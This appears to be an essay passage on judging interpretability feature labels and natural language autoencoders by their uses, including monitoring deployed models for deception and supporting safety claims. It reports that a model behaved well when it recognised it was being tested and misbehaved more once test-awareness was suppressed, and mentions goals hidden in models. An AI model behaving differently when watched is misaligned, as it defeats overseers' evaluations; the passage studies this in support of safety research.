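But a labeller can lower the target by writing a vaguer label. Suppose two people applying the label "important statements" agree with an F1 of only 0.5, while two people applying "statements containing a date" agree with an F1 of 0.98. A feature that matches the first label with an F1 of 0.5 would pass, and a feature that matches the second with an F1 of 0.9 would fail, although the second label is far more informative. The comparison with people therefore can't be the only requirement.

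### Predicting what happens when a feature is changed

A label can also describe what a feature does to the model's output. A researcher can test such a label by changing the feature's activation and checking whether the output changes as described.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The result could easily have contradicted the label, because someone who had misread the Texas feature would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento".

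But one prompt isn't always enough. The label "Texas" predicts this result, but so does "about to say Austin", if the replacement feature is really "about to say Sacramento". The researcher could distinguish the two labels by asking for the state's largest city. Swapping Texas for California should then change "Houston" to "Los Angeles", while swapping one capital for the other shouldn't.

Labels based on inputs may do badly on these tests even if they describe the inputs correctly. For example, the Llama neuron that pushes the model towards "John" has an automatic label that doesn't mention the name. This omission matters to someone who wants to edit the model, but not to someone who only wants to know which texts activate the neuron. It would make sense to give such a neuron two labels, one for its inputs and one for its effects.

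By this standard, a label can be loose about what activates a feature as long as it predicts the feature's effects. The main weakness is the effort required. Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin took a great deal of human work for a single prompt, and the researchers first had to train a second network to imitate the original. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list only three studies that evaluate labels by intervening on the model. There may be easier ways to decide which features are worth this effort. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report in preliminary work that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

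### Stating where a label fails

A feature label could come with a list of its known errors. For example, a label might read "starts with s, but often inactive on words containing 'st'". To write the list, researchers would look for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, and text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, then group the mistakes by kind. They could also add a few examples to the label, including near misses, much as people explain "game" by describing some games.

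A label can be quite inaccurate and still meet this standard, as long as the reader knows where not to rely on it. The weakness is that the list contains only the failures that someone has found. If a feature is active on all *n* test inputs of some kind, its true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. The highest rate that would give such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

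(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 successes in a row, the feature could still be failing on about 1 per cent of inputs like the ones tested, and its failure rate on other kinds of input could be higher.

### The virtues of a good explanation

A label with 50 exceptions may be accurate, but few people will want to read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss trade-offs like this as part of a more general question about what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They collect a list of virtues from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Any explanation must make testable predictions and identify causes. Among explanations that do, they give most weight to three virtues:

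- **Simplicity:** the explanation is short, or assumes few things.
- **Fruitfulness:** it succeeds on data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary:** nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up.

To make the last of these exact, they give an explanation *E* the score

log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

The first term measures how well *E* predicts the data, and *k* measures how complex *E* is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

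We can use this formula to decide how many exceptions a label should mention. Suppose adding an exception takes 20 bits and raises the probability that a reader gives to the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 on each input it covers. This fourfold increase is a gain of 2 bits per input, so the exception is worth adding if it covers more than ten inputs in the data. If it covers only five, it lowers the score, even if those five are the deceptive messages an auditor is looking for.

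The virtues can also conflict, and the list doesn't tell a researcher how much accuracy to give up for a simpler label. Some of them don't apply very well to single labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate sparse autoencoders poorly on whether they unify different observations or appeal to general laws. They wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. This is a fair criticism of the catalogue, but rewording a single label, such as "days of the week", won't address it.

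### What is the label for?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on later tasks as one kind of fruitfulness. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to put use first in *Disguised Queries*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He imagines a factory worker who sorts blue egg-shaped objects, called "bleggs", and red cubes, called "rubes", into two bins. Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. One day the worker finds a purple object that is otherwise like a blegg and wonders whether it really is one.

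He then learns that the factory sorts the objects because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. About 98 per cent of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, and so do 95 per cent of purple ones. For someone who wants vanadium, the purple object therefore belongs in the blegg bin, and there is nothing more to find out about its true category.

Whether a label applies can depend on why someone is asking. Suppose an object looks like an ordinary blegg but contains palladium. It should go in the rube bin. But nearly all bleggs glow in the dark, including those that contain palladium, so anyone who wants to know whether this one glows should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions, and that if it stood in for none, nobody would have a reason to ask it.

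The same is true of "Is this label right?" A researcher who asks this about the label "deception" may want to know whether the feature is worth an afternoon of study, whether to set off an alarm when it is active, or whether she can conclude that a model is honest when the feature stays inactive. One label could easily be good enough for the first purpose and useless for the last. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers have to name a use for a label before they can say how accurate it must be.

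People who publish labels in a directory don't know who will use them. Yudkowsky's example partly addresses this problem. "Blegg" is a useful word because bleggs share many properties, so it helps with questions that nobody had in mind when they began sorting. Similarly, a label that captures the general pattern behind a feature is more useful than one adjusted to a single task. Someone who adopts it for a new purpose would still have to test it for that purpose, just as the sorter couldn't assume that purple bleggs contain vanadium as often as blue ones.

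### Searching for features worth studying

Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model represents deception and searches 30,000 feature labels for related words. She gets 50 results, and eight turn out to be about deception. Checking what activates the other 42 takes some time, but she then discards them. Rough labels are fine here because she doesn't rely on them after the search.

The labels her search doesn't return matter more. If two other features respond to deception but have labels about "business correspondence", she will miss them, and her results won't show that they are missing. For this use, labels that are too broad are better than labels that are too narrow, even though a broad label would do badly in a strict test. She can also search without labels by giving the model deceptive texts and noting which units are active.

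Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of what SAEs are good for in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, based on their work at Google DeepMind. They find SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset for that purpose.

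### Monitoring a deployed model

Suppose a company uses a feature to monitor a deployed model. Out of every million messages, 100 are harmful. The feature is active on 90 per cent of the harmful messages and on 1 per cent of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would classify 94.5 per cent of messages correctly.

In use, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages. It also activates on 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, causing 9,999 false alarms. The company's reviewers therefore receive about 10,000 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is genuine. At two minutes per alert, they need over 330 hours to read them all.

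| Harmful messages caught | False-alarm rate | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every harmful message would hardly improve the reviewers' work, because they spend almost all their time on false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth would make nearly half the alerts genuine. The company can lower this rate by raising an alert only when the feature is strongly active, though it will probably catch fewer harmful messages. This is one reason to study how a feature's strength varies.

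The company could also send the 10,000 alerts to a second automatic check. If that check had the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would pass on 81 genuine alerts and about 100 false ones. The real result would probably be worse, since an unusual message may well confuse both checks. Still, a feature that is too inaccurate to be the only monitor can be a good first filter.

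Rewording the label doesn't change any of these numbers. If an engineer changes "deception" to "statements intended to mislead", the feature will still be active on exactly the same messages. Wording matters earlier, when someone chooses which feature to use and decides which test messages count as harmful. After that, the company needs to know the error rates on the kind of traffic it has, however well the label is worded. Once it has measured them, it could manage with a number as the label.

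### Supporting a claim that a model is safe

A label must meet a stricter standard when someone uses it to argue that a model is safe. An auditor might report that the deception feature was never active during her tests, and conclude that the model wasn't deceiving anyone. For this to be good evidence, the feature has to be active on nearly all the deception that could have occurred, including kinds that nobody put in the test set.

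The strength of her evidence depends on how often the feature catches deception. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is being deceptive in some situation. The feature is inactive, and its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of deception, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to about 1.1 per cent. If it catches only half, her estimate falls to 5.3 per cent. If she has only the label, she doesn't know how far to lower her estimate.

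This is a good argument for holding labels to a strict standard on error rates and coverage, but not for requiring a definition of deception. The standard is difficult to meet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a feature misses fewer than one case of deception in 1,000, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,000 varied and realistic cases with no misses. Convincing deceptions by a model that rarely deceives anyone are much harder to collect in that number than harmless messages.

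At the strict end, researchers can try to turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that guarantees a minimum level of performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this method, which is called compact proofs. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for large models. According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind work on SAEs, Nanda doesn't see a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, no feature label will support a strong safety claim by itself for the foreseeable future.

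Rough labels are much more useful for overturning a safety claim than for establishing one. Nanda and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had dropped to zero, but only because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need an exact account of that direction, because changing it was enough to reveal behaviour that anyone could check. To show that the model would never misbehave, they would have needed to know much more about it.

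A critic could say that the strict standard will backfire. If no label meets it, developers may leave interpretability out of their safety claims and rely entirely on tests of behaviour, which failed in this case. That would be a mistake, and the auditor's calculation suggests a way to avoid it. A feature that catches half of all deception is still worth including, as long as she reports that figure and doesn't use the label to imply that it catches all deception.

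### Judging labels by practical tasks

If the right standard depends on use, it makes sense to test labels and the methods behind them on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues argue for this from their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced a model's activity with few active units. They now say they couldn't tell what a better score meant. They learned far more from specific tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, and it doubts it could have made that decision confidently from the earlier measurements.

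Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more priority to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why they misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer be enough.

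The main objection is that people can get better at a task without getting closer to the goal behind it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly sympathetic review, calls this the risk that runs through the whole approach. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a test and miss every strategic lie. They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways the task could diverge from the goal, and change the task when it does. The objection doesn't favour the older measures, though, because how well an SAE reproduces a model's activity is also a proxy, and is further from anything people want to do with the SAE.

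Some critics think that practical tasks will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both for long, because they will end up favoring the tasks, which have a score. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research sometimes produces the most important discoveries, and think that part of the field should pursue it. They also point out that a task can test understanding, as when researchers try to discover a goal that somebody else has trained into a model.

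The critics' worry seems less pressing for feature labels than for the field as a whole. A great theory may have no use for decades, but people write labels for someone to read and use.

### Describing activity without fixed labels

Newer methods may make fixed labels less important, because they describe a model's activity at one moment instead of naming a feature permanently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two of them. An activation oracle is a version of a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the user seems to be a doctor. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short English description without needing a question.

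*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which use two copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into a description. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted list is close to the original, so the verbaliser learns to put useful information into the description. On a scale where always guessing the average list scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1, the NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

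In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. This is the same kind of test as swapping Texas for California, but it didn't require finding and labeling a feature first.

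An NLA's description concerns one list of activations, not every input that might activate a unit, so it doesn't state a membership condition. Nobody has to find a phrase that covers citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. But the reader still has to know whether the description is true, and success in training doesn't guarantee that it is. People can pick out a guest at a party as "the man with the martini" even if his glass contains only water. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can likewise contain enough information to identify a list of activations while being wrong about what they do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that recovering the activations doesn't check each claim in the description.

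NLA descriptions sometimes contain false claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text doesn't mention. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that such claims don't become rarer with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details, and proposed a different training method that largely limits these details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with the problem partly by telling readers where the descriptions fail. The general theme is usually right even if the details are wrong, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

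Descriptions with these faults can still help find problems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could check the data directly, so it didn't matter whether every phrase in the descriptions was correct.

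For monitoring, error rates matter as much as they do with fixed labels. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, reports that NLAs found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 4 per cent of ordinary conversations used for comparison. The difference is small enough to need careful statistics, and a monitor that flagged 4 per cent of a million ordinary messages would produce 40,000 alerts.

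Researchers have begun to test NLAs by what an auditor could do with them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, check whether the descriptions reveal knowledge that a model has not expressed, show that a hint misled it, or show that it is making something up. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.
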